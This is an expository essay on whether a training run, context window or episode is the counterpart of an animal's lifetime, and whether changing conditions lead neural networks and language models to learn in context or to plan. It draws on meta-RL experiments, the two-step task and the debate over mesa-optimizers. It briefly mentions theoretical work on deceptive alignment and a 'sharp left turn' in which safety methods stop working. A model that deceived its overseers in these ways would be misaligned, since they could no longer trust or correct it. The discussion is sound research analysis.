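In practice, a large language model's in-context learning depends on whether training ends before the model can memorize the conditions it repeatedly sees. No model could memorize every project, conversation and story it might be given later, so general in-context learning should remain useful. But a developer who trains a model on a small set of tasks for a very long time might get one that recognizes those tasks and fails to learn others.

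### How far pretraining resembles a series of lives

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The natural unit of experience at this stage is often a document rather than a full context window. Developers pack documents of different lengths into sequences of a fixed length. *SkyLadder* (2025) explains that they may also add a mask that stops the network from using one document while it predicts another. A 16,000-token window that holds twenty masked documents then counts as twenty short lifetimes.

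*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that masking attention between documents improves the loss when the documents are unrelated. When they are related, leaving the mask out helps. Ending a lifetime at a document boundary therefore loses little when the next document is unrelated, because nothing learned from the first would help with the second.

A single update covers many of these lives. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a maximum of 94.4 million tokens per update for the larger of its two models. That model trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would take at least 350,000 updates. An update of the maximum size would cover about 23,000 sequences of 4,000 tokens, the length used at the start of training, or about 94 sequences of a million tokens.

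In Ku and colleagues' experiments, all the prompts in an update shared one task, so the update could move the weights toward that task. An update in pretraining averages over many kinds of text, such as recipes, court rulings and computer programs. A preference that suits only one kind has little effect on the average, while an ability to pick up names and formats from context helps with nearly all of them. This favors learning in the activations, as did hiding the cheese in all four corners within one batch.

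The scoring also favors learning within the context window, because the model has to predict every token. Suppose a character's invented name appears 50 times in a novel. A model that doesn't use the context might lose 20 bits on each appearance, or 1,000 bits in total. A model that learns the name from the context might lose 20 bits the first time and 2 bits each time after that, or 118 in total. Learning reduces the loss from the second appearance onward, so it can help even in a short document. The first appearance still counts toward the loss, as the first meal did for the animal choosing between berries and roots.

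Studies of real training runs confirm that the ability develops, although slowly. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models saved at different points in pretraining. The prompts defined endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model saw three of the four possible combinations and had to produce the fourth. For many big things, the correct ending was "-or-nak", but the model could instead copy "-or-um", the ending for one big thing, from the most similar example.

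In the model tracked most closely, the similar example at first influenced the answer more than the definition the question asked for. The definition became the stronger influence somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the missing word without a list of options only at about 3.6 trillion. Of sixteen other training runs, four ended above the accuracy criterion. Long training eroded the use of context in the small experiments, but can also strengthen it, since models in the successful runs began combining rules from the context late in training.

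*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) gives some evidence that changing conditions help a model learn from context. A model trained on data from a generator that changed during training learned from context on a broad range of tasks, but models trained on fixed kinds of artificial data did not. The data may also have differed in other ways, so change may not be the only cause.

A context window least resembles a lifetime in the role of action. In pretraining, the text continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model predicts. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that training therefore gives a model no incentive to predict one word badly in order to do better on a later one. That holds for the predictions themselves, but training also propagates the loss on later tokens back to the activations at earlier ones. Pretraining can therefore favor storing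 information for later use, though it gives the model no incentive to explore or to choose actions for their effects.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining supplies what is missing, because the model writes, uses tools and receives the results within its context, and the reward depends on how the attempt turned out. The company Reflection generated over 100 million such attempts in four weeks of training, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When an attempt fits into one window, the context and the episode are the same unit, and the earlier conditions about memory, rewards and length apply to both.

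### Million-token windows and memory files

Context windows have become much longer. Beam and DeepSeek's V4 models have windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists the same length for the Claude model that the company released in June 2026. If each attempt at a maze takes 1,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 1,000 attempts, while a 4,000-token window holds four.

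A long context window can make a language model's lifetime more like an animal's. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) acknowledges that giving each simulated individual a single task per lifetime is unrealistic, since animals carry experience from one problem to the next. It suggests giving individuals several tasks without resetting their networks in between. Similarly, a language model with a million-token window can work through a series of tasks and apply what it learned in the first to the last.

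However, a model's useful lifetime can be shorter than its context window. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 128,000-token windows on artificial languages, using up to 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens. The models stopped improving before they had used all the examples, and their predictions later got worse. These were small models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

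Training may also include long lifetimes only near its end. DeepSeek extended its sequences from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, and Reflection added Beam's long window after pretraining. The early updates therefore could not train a model to use something it had read half a million tokens before. A model that uses its whole window well must have learned to do so in the late stages or carried over a skill from short contexts.

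If a context window counts as a lifetime, memory files make it less clear when that lifetime ends. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Claude create, read, change and delete files that persist between conversations. When it announced Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work using its own notes. A task that long does not fit in one window, so the notes have to carry information from one window to the next.

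A context with such notes is more like a day than a whole life, although the next context receives only what the model wrote down. Unlike genes, the files can pass particular facts to later contexts. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that converts the text in a context into an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model.

For this argument, notes lengthen the lifetime only if training rewards them. If a developer adds a memory tool to a finished model, the model may use it well, but that isn't evidence of selection for long lives, because no update depended on how a note affected a later session. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, later rewards counted toward earlier attempts, so the outer loop could favor useful notes. To apply this test to a released model with memory, we need to know how many linked sessions its training rewarded, which developers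 may not publish.

*Nested Learning* goes further and treats pretraining as in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. This definition removes the boundary between a context and a training run, and the biological argument depends on that boundary.

### The prediction for language models

If a context is a lifetime, what training produces depends on how often the same conditions return. Facts that hold in millions of contexts, such as the spelling of a common word, should end up in the weights. If a limited set of conditions keeps returning, a network with enough capacity and training should learn to recognize which of them it is facing. It should keep a general ability to learn from context if new conditions arrive faster than the weights can store them, and if the network can identify each context's conditions early enough to use them. Ordinary text meets these requirements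 well, so the comparison gives a good reason to expect in-context learning in language models.

It gives much less reason to expect planning from pretraining alone, where the model's choices have no consequences. Predicting what a chess player or an engineer will write next may require some model of their plans, but that requirement comes from the content of the text and would apply even if conditions never changed.

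When a model acts and receives rewards, a longer context can weaken the case for planning. In the earlier example, planning saves 58 tries each time conditions change. If each try takes 1,000 tokens, a million-token context holds 1,000 tries. Planning saves about 6 percent of them if conditions stay the same throughout, compared with 58 percent if conditions change every 100 tries. A longer window therefore strengthens the case for planning only if it also includes more changes that the model must adapt to.

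Developers could test this by training two models on the same tasks in the same order, with the same number of updates. One would keep its context when conditions changed, and the other would start a new context at every change. If the context is the right counterpart of a lifetime, the first model should become better than the second at noticing a change and revising what it has learned.

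## Counting the whole training run as the lifetime

If a whole training run is one life, the weights correspond to an animal's synapses, as they did in the prefrontal models. But the argument from changing environments also requires genes and a process that selects among them, and on this reading both lie outside the run.

### The program as the genome

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, suggested that the counterpart of the genome is the program that trains the network:

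| In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

In the maze example, the program fixes the number of weights, draws their random starting values and applies the update formula. It contains nothing about any particular maze, just as a genome contains no map of an animal's surroundings. The table has no row for evolution because engineers take its place. They design the learning algorithm on purpose, by studying how learning works, testing ideas and correcting mistakes.

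Byrnes offered this comparison as an alternative to a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. In that forecast, an automated search such as gradient descent would design a learner that people did not understand. The learner would then learn without further updates from the search, as people learn without further evolution.

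A search that copied evolution closely would train a learner from scratch until it was competent, alter its design slightly and start from scratch again. Each run would have to last until the learner acquired a common-sense understanding of the world. That takes people years, and Byrnes guesses that an early AI system would need weeks or months at least. Suppose it needs three months, and developers test 1,000 designs at a time and keep the best. In ten years they complete 40 rounds. Picking one design out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, so the search yields about 400 bits, enough to set a dozen numbers precisely. Such a search could tune a learning algorithm that people had designed, but could hardly invent one.

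Developers could save time by carrying the learner's knowledge over from one version to the next, or by writing its initial knowledge themselves. Either way, they would have to design how the learner stores knowledge, which would mean designing much of the learner.

The remaining possibility is that gradient descent builds a network that already has a lot of knowledge and can keep adding to it without further weight updates. Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution would work best in this case, and that the argument against it is weakest here. One doubt is whether training would reward this kind of learning. If training rewards a network for answering questions about a biology textbook, the network can learn from the book when given it, or it can already have the contents in its weights. The more the weights already hold, the less the network gains from learning. Evolution avoided this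 problem because a genome of less than a gigabyte cannot store the knowledge in a brain with over 100 trillion synapses. The other doubt is that two quite different algorithms would have to solve the same problem, with gradient descent building up knowledge in the weights and the learned algorithm building it up in the activations.

Training on varied text partly resolves the doubt about incentives, because no network can store the names in a novel that nobody has written yet. The doubt remains for textbook biology, which is the same in every context.

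### What an animal's death deletes

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, made a similar comparison by counting learning steps. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew far faster than evolution could have improved them.

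At a conservative two updates per second over 20 years, a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. In most species, everything learned through those updates is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, that is equivalent to about 120,000 updates. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to this change, which let learning accumulate across generations.

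AI developers put most of their computation into one large run, in which every update builds on the last. They do not start a vast number of learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, adjust the design once and delete them all. *A lens on the sharp left turn* sums up Pope's view of current training as "more like a single, continuous lifetime".

Pope also cites experiments in which researchers nested one learning process inside another. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop, which is still far less than a factor of a billion. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

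In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope explains that "inner optimizer" here means the brain's basic learning process rather than the intelligence it produces. The closest counterpart in AI is the basic training process, so gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, whereas Hubinger and colleagues compared it with evolution.

Pope writes about the speed of AI progress and its consequences for safety, not about planning. But if Pope is right to count the whole training run as the lifetime, a training run lacks the outer loop that the argument from changing environments relies on.

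### Which process has to cope with the change

When conditions change during a training run, the algorithm that updates the weights has to adjust them to the new conditions. Suppose the best value for a weight flips between 0 and 1 every 10 updates, and each update moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way toward the current best value. If the fraction is 1 percent, the weight stays near 0.5 and its average error is 0.50. If the fraction is 50 percent, the average error is 0.20. A developer can reduce the error by choosing a larger fraction, but the updates cannot change the fraction because they change only the weight.

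The same goes for planning. If the mazes change too fast for trial-and-error training, a developer can switch to an algorithm that learns a model of the maze and searches it for routes. This planner would be in the code, where anyone could read it, so the argument would give no reason to expect a second one in the weights.

A network might still learn to plan during the run, as a person learns to think ahead in chess. Byrnes expects that reinforcement learning can teach a chain of reasoning the same way it teaches a sequence of actions. But the network could learn to plan even if conditions never changed, as with the maze solver that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

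Planning may also take a lot of computation for a network to learn and run. Searching through routes means following one, recording how it ends, and going back to try another. Byrnes thinks a standard recurrent network is so badly suited to this that it might run the search orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. A commenter on the post expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold for almost any useful algorithm, if designers choose a network that suits their hardware. The smaller the slowdown, the more plausible it is that training would produce a worthwhile planner.

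For the biological argument to apply at this level, someone would have to repeat whole runs and select among them. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, sets out what that would involve. As in the comparison by Byrnes, a training run is one lifetime, and a series of runs is a series of generations. Between runs, an outer loop adjusts the starting weights θ₀ and the learning algorithm *A* to raise

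*M*(θ₀, *A*) = *L*(θ₁) + *L*(θ₂) + … + *L*(θ_N)

Here θₙ stands for the weights after *n* updates, and *L* measures how well the network performs with them. In Grimmer's model of childhood, every failure carries a risk of death, and *L* is the logarithm of the chance of surviving a task. A learner that survives three tasks with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 has an 85 percent chance of surviving all three. Since logarithms turn products into sums, adding up the *L* values gives the logarithm of that overall chance, which includes the risk from early mistakes.

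Standard training has no such loop. It starts from random weights and uses a hand-written learning algorithm. Grimmer objects that this builds in the assumption that minds begin nearly blank, which an evolutionary simulation could test instead.

### In-context learning as a learner that nobody wrote

Even if nothing selects among runs, the finished network may contain a learning algorithm. Commenters on the 2021 post pointed to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody wrote the algorithm that GPT-3 used to learn from those examples, unlike the algorithm that trained the model.

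Byrnes replied that activations can recombine familiar ideas but cannot support many layers of new ideas that build on one another. Someone who has never seen a banana hat would understand one immediately, without changing any synapses, but nobody can learn linear algebra that way. A commenter answered that an AI system could learn linear algebra by writing what it learned to an external memory, or by keeping it in a very large temporary state.

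Longer context windows have since strengthened the commenter's case. In the 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that a coding model can read an entire code base into its context, while a new employee might need six months to get to know it. He compared a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading.

Space for activations is also less of a constraint than it was. In another interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel gives figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. The weights store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of activations. A million-token context would therefore fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space the weights need at 16 bits each. However, the model computes those activations from only a few megabytes of text, so the context supplies far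 less new information than its size in memory suggests.

The experiments by Ku and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues are harder to fit with the idea that change tests only the hand-written algorithm. In both, repeated changes during training led networks to learn in their activations. If the whole run is one life, changes within that life shaped the learner inside the network.

But in both cases, the network had recent information about current conditions in its input or its memory. Without it, a network can adapt only through further updates. An inner learner can also arise within a single life, as it did in Harlow's monkeys, so its presence would not show that anything like natural selection had taken place.

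### Selection among training programs

A commenter on the 2021 post wanted to restore evolution to the table with a row comparing genomes, which compete over millions of generations, to code libraries, which compete over thousands of days. Developers do copy the programs that work best and abandon the rest. But in his comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope rejects this kind of fix, arguing that programmers choose a learning algorithm for reasons that have little in common with the causes that shaped brains.

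Another commenter cited an automated search for learning algorithms, by Co-Reyes and colleagues, that rediscovered a standard reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen a short formula to fit into what would be thousands of lines of hand-written code, and that its designers had made sure the known method was among the options.

Such a search can design more when each run is shorter. Testing 1,000 designs at a time would yield about 87,000 bits in a year with one-hour runs, compared with 400 bits in ten years with three-month runs. Pope notes that developers already use small models to tune the training of large ones. But a search based on one-hour runs can only favor abilities that show within an hour. To select for networks that cope with change, the search would have to change conditions during each run and score the network afterward.

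Since 2021, AI systems have also taken over much of the programming. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. An AI system may therefore write the next learning algorithm. That could greatly speed up the search, but the algorithm would still be ordinary code that people could inspect.

### Why pretraining may do part of evolution's work

Treating a training run as one lifetime leaves out how little a network starts with compared with an animal. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, is wary of comparing AI systems with animals for this reason. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have supplied most of that ability. Nobody knows how to evolve a useful AI system, so developers start with pretraining instead, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution" in the interview with Patel.

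Patel objected that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that during pretraining the network both absorbs facts and develops the internal machinery for learning from context. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". That would make the weights more like a genome, which passes on a way of learning but few facts.

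Amodei places training between evolution and human learning for a similar reason. Language models start from random weights, as Wang also noted, and Amodei told Patel that they need trillions of words, far more than any person sees.

The amount of text used in training supports this view. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day would have heard 730 billion words over 100,000 years. DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on many times as much text, 33 trillion tokens. At that rate, one person would hear about 146 million words in 20 years, so the model trained on roughly as much text as 200,000 people would hear in that time.

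Measured by the amount of text, a training run looks more like a lineage than a life. But the argument from changing environments depends on individuals losing what they learned and on selection among them, and training on more text provides neither. Karpathy and Amodei give good reasons to think that training does some of what evolution does, but they don't show that it does so in a way that would favor planners.

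### Experiments with both evolution and learning

Researchers can build the missing loop into a simulation. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Thomas Miconi gave networks of 70 neurons three ways to store information. Activations held what had happened within a trial, changeable connections held what the network had learned about its current task, and a genome carried information from one generation to the next. The genome set each connection's initial strength and how readily it would change.

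In every trial, a network saw two signals in turn, each either 0 or 1, and had to respond with 0 or 1. The task determined which response was correct for each pair of signals. A network's life was 400 trials of one task. After each trial, its connections changed according to how well it had done, and these changes accumulated over its life. Selection depended only on performance in the last 100 trials, so a network had time to learn. Each generation had 500 networks, and evolution ran for 1,000 generations.

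During evolution, Miconi never gave the networks the task of deciding whether the two signals were the same. He also left out the task with the opposite answers, so that networks could not evolve a solution to it and then reverse their answers. Networks from the first generation learned little. After 1,000 generations, the evolved networks could learn the unfamiliar task within a single life, from the signals and rewards alone.

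Two further experiments tested whether all three kinds of storage were necessary. Without changeable connections, the networks failed to learn even the tasks they had evolved on, and doubling the number of neurons did not help. But networks had some success when the connections among just 10 neurons could change, so the benefit did not come only from a large increase in memory.

In the other experiment, Miconi replaced evolution with one long life of 1,000 tasks and kept the changes to the connections from one task to the next. Performance on the unfamiliar task stayed at chance. This is the closest of these experiments to treating a whole run as a life, and it suggests that a long and varied life cannot always replace selection. However, the long life contained 400,000 trials, whereas the evolving population went through 200 million. The learning rule was also a simple one that adjusts connections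 after random disturbances, and gradient descent is much more effective. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a long training run can do.

Selection can also act on networks that learn by gradient descent. In a recent simulation, researchers scored each network after brief training, but its offspring inherited the weights it had before training. The networks had to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, newborn networks were no better at this task than untrained ones, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

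Part of this speedup, which looks like the result of selection for fast learning, may come from larger starting weights, which can make gradient descent faster. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and every generation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, the noise alone would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.6, roughly ten times the original spread. Breeding networks with the same noise but without selection would separate the two effects.

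Both simulations include the births, deaths and inheritance that ordinary training lacks, and in both, later generations learned faster or better than the first. Neither simulation required the networks to plan. Miconi's networks had to remember and combine two signals, and the other networks only had to associate items with their attributes.

### If the weights keep changing after release

Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. If training is a lifetime, a released model resembles an adult that can no longer form lasting memories. Byrnes expected AGI to keep updating its weights during use, as brains do. A system working on a hard question for ten minutes could then store in its weights what it worked out in the first five minutes and build on it in the last five. The same algorithm would handle training and use, and the lifetime would have no fixed end.

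The commenters disagreed about how necessary it is for the weights to change during use. One expected AI systems to alternate between periods of training and periods of use that last days or more, with external memory holding new knowledge between training periods. Another was sure the weights would have to change during use, but wanted to know which algorithm would change them. If it were ordinary gradient descent with smaller steps, training would look more like learning within a life. If training had produced a new update rule, the comparison with evolution would still fit the earlier part of training.

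Reports from 2025 and early 2026 describe systems that had not reached this point. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, wrote that publicly available models could accumulate new knowledge only within a context window or during further training. Karpathy told Patel later that year that one could not just tell a model something and expect it to remember. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that there was a good chance of solving continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job, within a year or two. One approach he mentioned was to make contexts longer, which would extend a lifetime measured by the context window but leave the weights unchanged.

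The effect of continued updates on the biological argument depends on what happens to the copies of a model. Suppose a company gives 1,000 customers their own copies, and each copy updates its weights for a month. If the company merges what the copies learned into the main model, their learning survives and the main model's lifetime continues. If it deletes the copies and uses their scores to adjust the starting weights for the next 1,000, each batch is a generation. What a copy learned is then lost, and the copy affects the next generation only through its score. Rapid change within the month would favor starting weights that cope well with change, much as it favors such genes in the biological argument. Selection would be slow, though, with only 12 generations a year.

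### Where a planner should appear

If a training run is a lifetime, the argument predicts changes in the training program. Developers who repeatedly train networks in changing conditions, and keep the programs that do best, should end up with algorithms that relearn quickly, or with algorithms that plan if relearning by trial and error is still too slow. This should only happen if they score performance during or after a change. A developer who tests each finished network once, in fixed conditions, has no reason to prefer a program that adapts quickly.

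The argument predicts much less about the weights of a single network. If conditions change slowly, the updates should build habits and later replace them. If conditions change faster, the updates should produce a compromise between habits, like the weight that stayed near the middle, unless the network can detect the current conditions from its context. If it can, training may produce an inner learner, for the same reasons that apply to episodes and context windows.

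Researchers could look for such a learner by counting how many updates a network needs to recover after each change. If it needs as many after the hundredth change as after the first, the run has only been replacing one set of habits with another. If it needs fewer, the updates have built something that helps the network adapt, which could be a planner or just a faster way of forming habits.

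## Checking whether the result is planning or only adaptation

A network that recovers quickly after a change has adapted, but it may not have planned. It may form habits faster, as networks did in the slot-machine tasks. Or it may recognize a familiar condition and give a response it learned for that condition in training. Anyone who argues that changing environments produce planners therefore needs a way to tell planning from these simpler kinds of adaptation.

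### The two-step task

The usual test is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The rat task described earlier is one version. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their prefrontal network on another for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The transitions were again 80/20, with left usually leading to outcome A and right to outcome B, and they stayed the same throughout training. One outcome was rewarded with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. These probabilities had a 2.5 percent chance of swapping before each trial, so they swapped about once every 40 trials.

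If A is currently the better outcome, choosing left brings a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and choosing right brings one with probability 0.26. A habit learner and a planner can both find the better side, but they react differently to a rare transition.

If the rare transition brings a reward, the habit learner repeats its choice and the planner switches, as in the earlier example. If it brings no reward, they do the opposite. Suppose both start with every value at 0.5 and move a value one-fifth of the way toward each new result. After choosing left and finding no reward at B, the habit learner lowers its value for left to 0.4 and switches. The planner instead lowers its value for B to 0.4. This makes left worth 0.48 and right 0.42, so the planner stays with left.

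| Result of choosing left | Habit learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| A (common), reward | Left | Left |
| A (common), no reward | Right | Right |
| B (rare), reward | Left | Right |
| B (rare), no reward | Right | Left |

These are tendencies, so researchers measure how often a learner repeats its choice after each kind of result. People and rodents typically show at least some of the planner's pattern.

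Wang and Kurth-Nelson froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 further episodes. It showed the planner's pattern, as did the networks from their other training runs, eight in all. An ordinary habit-building algorithm had trained these networks, so they made choices by a different method from the one that trained them. A planning algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the network's own prediction errors. Those of a habit algorithm explained almost nothing beyond what they shared with the planner's.

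In an earlier version by Wang and colleagues, the transitions were 75/25 and the better outcome stayed the same for a whole episode. The network showed the planner's pattern in that version too. If an episode is a lifetime, the pattern appeared both when rewards changed only between lifetimes and when they also changed within one.

### How a habit can imitate a planner

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulates learners that produce the planner's pattern without working out the consequences of their actions. One learner uses the last result as a cue. It chooses left after a reward at A or no reward at B, and right after a reward at B or no reward at A. These are the planner's choices in the table, but the learner can acquire them as four ordinary habits, one for each kind of result.

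The cue works well in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's version of the task. The last result points to the better outcome 90 percent of the time, or 88 percent after allowing for swaps. A learner that follows it can expect a reward on 0.88 × 0.74 + 0.12 × 0.26 = 68 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random and 74 percent for always knowing the better outcome. Four habits can therefore achieve about three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

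Another learner tracks a hidden state: which outcome, A or B, is currently more likely to be rewarded. Suppose it gives A a 95 percent probability of being the better outcome, and then gets a reward at B. A reward at B is nine times as likely if B is better, so the estimated probability that B is better rises from 5 percent to about 32 percent, and the learner still favors left. A second reward at B would raise the probability to about 81 percent, and the learner would switch to right. It follows a stored rule to choose right when B is better, without calculating that right usually leads to B.

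Akam and colleagues found that the hidden-state learner earned about as much reward as a planner and behaved very similarly. Both update an estimate of where the rewards are. A planner then combines that estimate with its knowledge of transitions each time it chooses, while the hidden-state learner looks up a response that worked before.

A habit learner can look like a planner if researchers count only repeated choices. In a simplified task with 80/20 transitions and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, Akam and colleagues' habit learner earned a reward on 59.4 percent of trials, so it must have chosen the better side about 76 percent of the time. At that rate, about 93 percent of rewarded common transitions follow a correct choice, but only 44 percent of rewarded rare transitions do. A habit learner tends to have a stronger preference when it chooses correctly, so it is more likely to repeat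 its choice after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one, even though it doesn't track transitions. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by accounting for whether each choice was correct in their analysis.

They had simplified the task because the original gave learners little reason to plan. In the original, the planner earned a reward on 55.7 percent of trials and the habit learner on 55.8 percent. In the simplified task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9 percent of trials, but the clearer rewards also helped the imitations of planning earn more. A task that rewards planning may therefore still favor a simpler strategy.

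Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their result was open to other interpretations, citing Akam and colleagues. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson replied with a regression that measured how the results of each of the last five trials affected the next choice. If a learner uses only the last result as a cue, earlier trials should have no effect. In the network, as in rats, older results still affected the next choice, but their influence gradually faded.

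This rules out the four habits but not the hidden-state learner, which also combines evidence from several trials. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the regression results for that learner looked very much like the planner's. Comparing prediction errors doesn't distinguish the two either, because Wang and Kurth-Nelson's planning algorithm also tracked which outcome was better. A network that tracked the better outcome and then looked up its response could have matched the algorithm's reward predictions.

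Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, examined this by training recurrent networks on the two-stage task, fitting four families of models to the networks' choices and analyzing the networks' activations. Planning and hidden-state models fitted the choices best overall, but only the hidden-state model's predicted choice probabilities matched the networks' trial by trial. With further training, the networks' activity became closer to that model.

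The two-step result is therefore good evidence of adaptation within an episode but poor evidence of planning. During training, rewards moved between outcomes, but the usual outcome of going left was always A. The weights could therefore store the rule "go right when B is better", and a network that had learned this rule could choose correctly without planning.

### Changing what a planner has to know

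A better test would change the transitions. If left began to lead mostly to B, a hidden-state learner that correctly believes B is better would still go right and earn a reward on only 26 percent of trials. A planner that had noticed the change would go left and earn a reward on 74 percent.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the two-step task built on this idea. The common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so a reward at B does not always indicate the same choice. A subject therefore can't succeed with a fixed habit of choosing an action based on where the last reward was.

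Networks trained on such reversals could still pass the test without planning. With two possible sets of transitions and two possible locations for the better reward, there are only four conditions, and a network could learn to recognize each one and store a response for it. If there were eight choices, each leading mainly to a different one of eight outcomes, there would be 40,320 ways to pair them. With one good outcome among the eight, that makes 322,560 conditions. A separate response for each would be hard to learn, whereas looking for the choice that leads to the good outcome works in all of them. Variety in training favors planning more strongly when the things that vary combine to produce many conditions.

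Psychologists have long used another test with animals, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for one flavor of food and a second lever for another. The experimenters then make one flavor unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and let the rat choose between the levers while neither delivers food. A rat that considers what each lever leads to should avoid the one for the unpleasant flavor. A rat acting from habit should show no such preference, because pressing that lever has never had a bad result.

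According to Akam and colleagues, animals often pass this test early in training but can fail it after long practice. An animal that can plan may not do so every time it acts, and choices it first made by planning may become habits if conditions stay the same. Long training complicates the biological side of the argument too. Akam and colleagues suggest that highly trained animals could learn to use a reward's location as a cue, and so appear to plan in the two-step task without planning.

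### The dispute over Botvinick's interview

AI safety researchers argued in 2020 over what meta-RL shows. Adam Scholl's post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, had summarized an interview with Botvinick, the senior researcher on the prefrontal theory. Botvinick said that when his group at DeepMind trained networks with memory on related tasks, a second learning algorithm emerged as if "out of thin air". Scholl took this to mean that Botvinick thought such algorithms were a common result of training. One reader first called it evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid, but became less sure after reading the replies.

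Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating the result as important new evidence, calling it "extremely basic RL theory". In a slot-machine task, the network's input doesn't show which lever is better, so the network has to infer it from earlier pulls. This is called partial observability, and it means that a good policy has to depend on the history of observations. Any good policy that training produces will therefore change its choices as results come in. Shah accepted that this learning takes place in the activations, and thought that both "conditioning on observations" and "a separate learning algorithm" were reasonable descriptions of it.

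Scholl answered that most of the researchers had published on machine learning before, so it seemed unlikely that ignorance of the theory alone explained their surprise. Duan and colleagues had also described a network that learned in its activations.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, agreed with Shah that the evidence was not new. Hubinger added that it did not reveal the networks' internal structure, so it was not really evidence about mesa-optimization.

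A slot machine with two unrelated levers shows why behavior cannot settle whether a program is planning or only adapting. In an episode of ten pulls, the best choice depends only on how often each lever has paid so far and how often it has not. At most nine results come before any pull, so these four counts have 715 possible combinations. Somebody could work out the best pull for each combination in advance and write the answers in a table. A program that reads the table would make exactly the same choices as a program that searches through possible futures before every pull. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the program that reads the table is like the bottle cap, because the searching took place before it ran.

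With 100 pulls, the table would need about 4.4 million entries. A network could not learn each one separately, but it might not need to search either. Another commenter on Scholl's post pointed to research suggesting that these networks track only the few quantities an ideal Bayesian learner would need, then apply a fairly simple decision rule to them. The hidden-state learner handles the two-step task the same way.

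Shah's point supports half of the inference from animals to networks. If conditions vary from one lifetime to the next and a network has to discover them, there is a strong theoretical reason to expect it to adapt, but no similar reason to expect it to search internally. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, goes further, saying that learned planning will probably emerge as reinforcement-learning systems grow. Evidence for that has to come from tasks that stored responses can't solve, or from examining the networks' internals.

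### New places and new goals

Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, designed tasks of this kind. Each episode put an agent in a new environment and gave it a series of goals there. One task used a small grid of symbols, and another used street networks from real cities.

A place with 16 locations has 240 combinations of start and goal. An agent that has explored the whole place has seen every connection, but it has probably traveled only a few of the 240 routes. To take a short route to a new goal, it has to combine connections it observed on separate trips. It cannot have stored the route in its weights, because the place did not exist in earlier episodes.

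Advanced reinforcement-learning agents with memory did badly on both tasks. Ritter and colleagues traced the failure to planning, since the agents could gather knowledge about a new place but could not combine it into routes. They then built a network that repeatedly processes its stored observations before it acts. It did two to three times as well as the nearest alternative and learned to find its way around unfamiliar city maps within one episode.

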